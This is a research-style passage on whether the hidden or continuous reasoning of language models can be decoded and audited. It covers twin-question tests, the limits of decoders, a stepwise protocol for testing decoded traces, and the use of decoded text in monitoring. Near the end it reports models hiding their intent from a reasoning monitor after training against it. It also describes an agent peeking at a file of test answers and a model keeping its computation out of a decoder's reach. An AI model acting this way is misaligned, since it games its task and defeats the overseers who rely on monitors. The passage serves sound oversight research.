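A decoder that scores well on written solutions may still be unable to decode the model's own reasoning. When Ouali and colleagues used 32 vectors instead of eight, the decoder reproduced 99.4% of unseen written solutions exactly, up from 96.8%. But the accuracy of solutions decoded from the model's own vectors fell from 53.2% to 32.3%, because the larger set was harder for the model to generate.

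Patchscopes, which *Reading Between the Dots* mentions as a possible next step, copies a hidden state into a separate prompt that asks a language model to interpret it. Here too, the model can fill gaps in its description with information learned in training.

### The twin-question test

To test whether a model's answer follows its hidden reasoning, Ouali and colleagues change one number in a question to create a "twin" with a different answer. They then run the model on the original question but give it the hidden reasoning from the twin. For example, changing 7 to 8 in (7 + 5) × 4 − 9 gives a twin whose answer is 43. If the model uses the hidden reasoning, we expect it to answer 43 to the original question.

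The table shows how often this happened on GSM8K and how often a question's decoded reasoning contained every expected intermediate result in the right order.

| Method | Answer follows the twin | All intermediate results decoded in order |
|---|---|---|
| Written CoT | 97.2% | – |
| Coconut | 7.3% | 19.1% |
| CODI | 31.8% | 38.5% |
| FLaRe before the final stage | 39.7% | 46.0% |
| FLaRe after the final stage | 37.3% | 48.6% |

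Coconut's low score is unsurprising because it was only about one point more accurate than a no-CoT model in tests on Llama-3.2-1B. Many of FLaRe's failures occur because the model can't solve the twin question. When it had answered both questions in a pair correctly, it followed the twin 91% of the time before the final training stage and 76% after it. The final stage made the model more accurate but seemingly less reliant on the hidden reasoning.

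The test shows that the vectors influence the answer, but not that the decoded text describes this influence correctly. Ouali and colleagues therefore also used twins in which the changed number alters an intermediate result. They report that the decoded solution usually contained the twin's value, and that the answer followed this reasoning far more often than with the other methods. This result links the decoded text to the answer more directly than recovery rates do, but because the test replaces all the vectors at once, it can't show that the answer depends on each written step.

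The last column also favours FLaRe. For Coconut and CODI, the researchers read only the highest-ranked token at each thought, while FLaRe's decoder wrote out a full solution. A decoder trained on ordered solutions tends to write the steps in order, regardless of how the vectors store them.

### What the text can hide

The reader may supply the order of a trace in simpler methods too. The filler pipeline adds up scores over all positions, so its list of tokens doesn't show which value came first. In the earlier example of a system of equations, the model has to go from 50 to 100, 79, 158 and finally 129. On such problems, the pipeline ranks the third value among its top five numbers 95% of the time, the fourth 86%, the answer 65%, the second 42% and the starting number 22%. A judge that wrote out all five in sequence would have to work out the order by doing the arithmetic. Separate lens readings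 suggest that this order is probably right.

High recovery rates can also be misleading if they cover only correct answers. With ten dots as filler, Sonnet named both facts for 83.6% of DeepSeek V3's wrong answers on two-fact addition and 82.4% of its correct ones. The presence of the right two facts in a trace therefore does not indicate whether the model added them correctly.

A correct solution can be present even when the model gives a different answer. In one GSM8K problem, Bailey receives $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100, and the question is how much she had at the start. The solution is 5 × 8 = 40 and 100 − 40 = 60. Coconut on GPT-2 answered 140, as if it had added 40 instead of subtracting it. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's search still found the correct solution among the ten highest-ranked tokens, although 140 ranked much higher than 60. Across the models, the search found a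 correct solution for 24% to 36% of wrong answers. Someone looking only for the expected reasoning could easily miss the reasoning the model seems to have followed.

Most of these tests also use tasks in which every step has a short name, such as a number or a city. A plan or an intent to deceive has no single token for the logit lens to find. The Jacobian lens, from a 2026 paper by Wes Gurnee and colleagues on representations that a model can put into words, also reads hidden states as tokens, so it probably has the same limit, according to *Reading Between the Dots*. A capable judge might infer a goal from related words in the list, but the more the judge infers, the harder it is to separate what was in the hidden states from what the judge added.

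### How to test a decoded trace

Suppose a model uses six continuous thoughts and answers 39 to (7 + 5) × 4 − 9, and a decoder outputs "7 + 5 = 12, 12 × 4 = 48, 48 − 9 = 39". We could test this trace as follows.

1. **Check that the decoder reads the thoughts.** Keep the decoder's settings fixed, and hide the question from it if possible. If it needs the question, show it ours but give it the thoughts from (8 + 3) × 5 − 6. It should now write 11, 55 and 49. If it still writes 12 and 48, it is solving our question itself.
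2. **Remove the evidence.** If the decoder works from a list of tokens, replace 12 and 48 with random numbers. If it still writes 12 and 48, it must be inferring them from something else.
3. **Test another solution.** The model could instead compute 7 × 4 = 28 and 5 × 4 = 20, then add them to get 48. Change the question to (8 + 4) × 4 − 9. The decoded trace predicts that 12 will stay the same, while the other solution predicts that 28 and 20 will become 32 and 16.
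4. **Check that the thoughts matter.** Replace them with average thoughts that contain nothing about this question. If the model still answers 39, it can reach the answer another way, so the trace may not describe the computation behind its answer.
5. **Move the thoughts.** Take the thoughts from (8 + 5) × 4 − 7, whose answer is 45, and use them with the original question. If they supply 13 or 52, the model should answer 52 − 9 = 43. If they supply only the finished answer, it should answer 45. To test the first step in particular, replace only the thought that decodes to 12 and let the model recompute the later ones.
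6. **Repeat the tests on many questions, including wrong answers.** If the model answers 41, the trace should end in 41 and show where the calculation went wrong. Apply the same decoder to a pause-as-thought model as well, to see whether the trace has anything to do with feeding hidden states back.

A failure at step 1 or 2 means we can't trust the decoder, but it doesn't show that the thoughts are empty. A trace that passes the first three steps but fails the last three may still correctly describe something in the hidden states, though it isn't good evidence of how the model reached its answer.

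### Two views of hidden reasoning

*Reading Between the Dots* argues that reasoning missing from the text can still be visible to an auditor with access to the hidden states. Aswal and colleagues are more cautious about continuous thoughts, which they describe as "hidden computation, not hidden explanation". They think the numbers we can decode from a thought don't explain why the model gave its answer.

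These views are compatible, and each fits the evidence from the models it is based on. In DeepSeek V3, the pipeline recovers values from the filler without labels, and transplants show that the filler's contents can change the answer. In small models with continuous thoughts, similar patterns appear without any feedback, and on some tasks the answer hardly depends on the thoughts. The evidence therefore supports calling some hidden computation partly auditable, but not treating a decoded trace as the model's own explanation.

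The first view suggests using decoded text as an alarm for monitoring. If an agent is meant to fix a program, and its filler repeatedly decodes to the name of a file with the test answers, someone should investigate, even if the text doesn't fully explain what the agent is doing. But the recovery rates above come from sums, equations and spelling, with models that weren't trying to hide anything, so we can't use them to estimate how often such an alarm would miss misconduct or go off when there is none.

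The second view implies that a harmless-looking trace shouldn't reassure anyone, because the decoder may have corrected an error or the vocabulary may have no word for the relevant computation. A monitor should therefore keep checking what the model does as well as reading the decoded text.

Both uses require the model's hidden states. An outsider can get these from an open-weight model but not from Claude, Gemini or GPT, so for those models the developer would have to run the decoder or give an auditor access. The hidden states also take up a lot of storage, about 50 megabytes per question in the experiments in *Reading Between the Dots*.

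Developers should also be careful about rewarding a model for decoded text that looks good. *Reading Between the Dots* cites work by Baker and colleagues in which strong training against a monitor of written reasoning led models to hide their intent from it. The reward in Discrete Latent Reasoning differs because it favours useful solutions instead of penalising suspicious ones. But a model trained to produce harmless-looking decoded text could learn to keep the relevant computation where the decoder can't read it.
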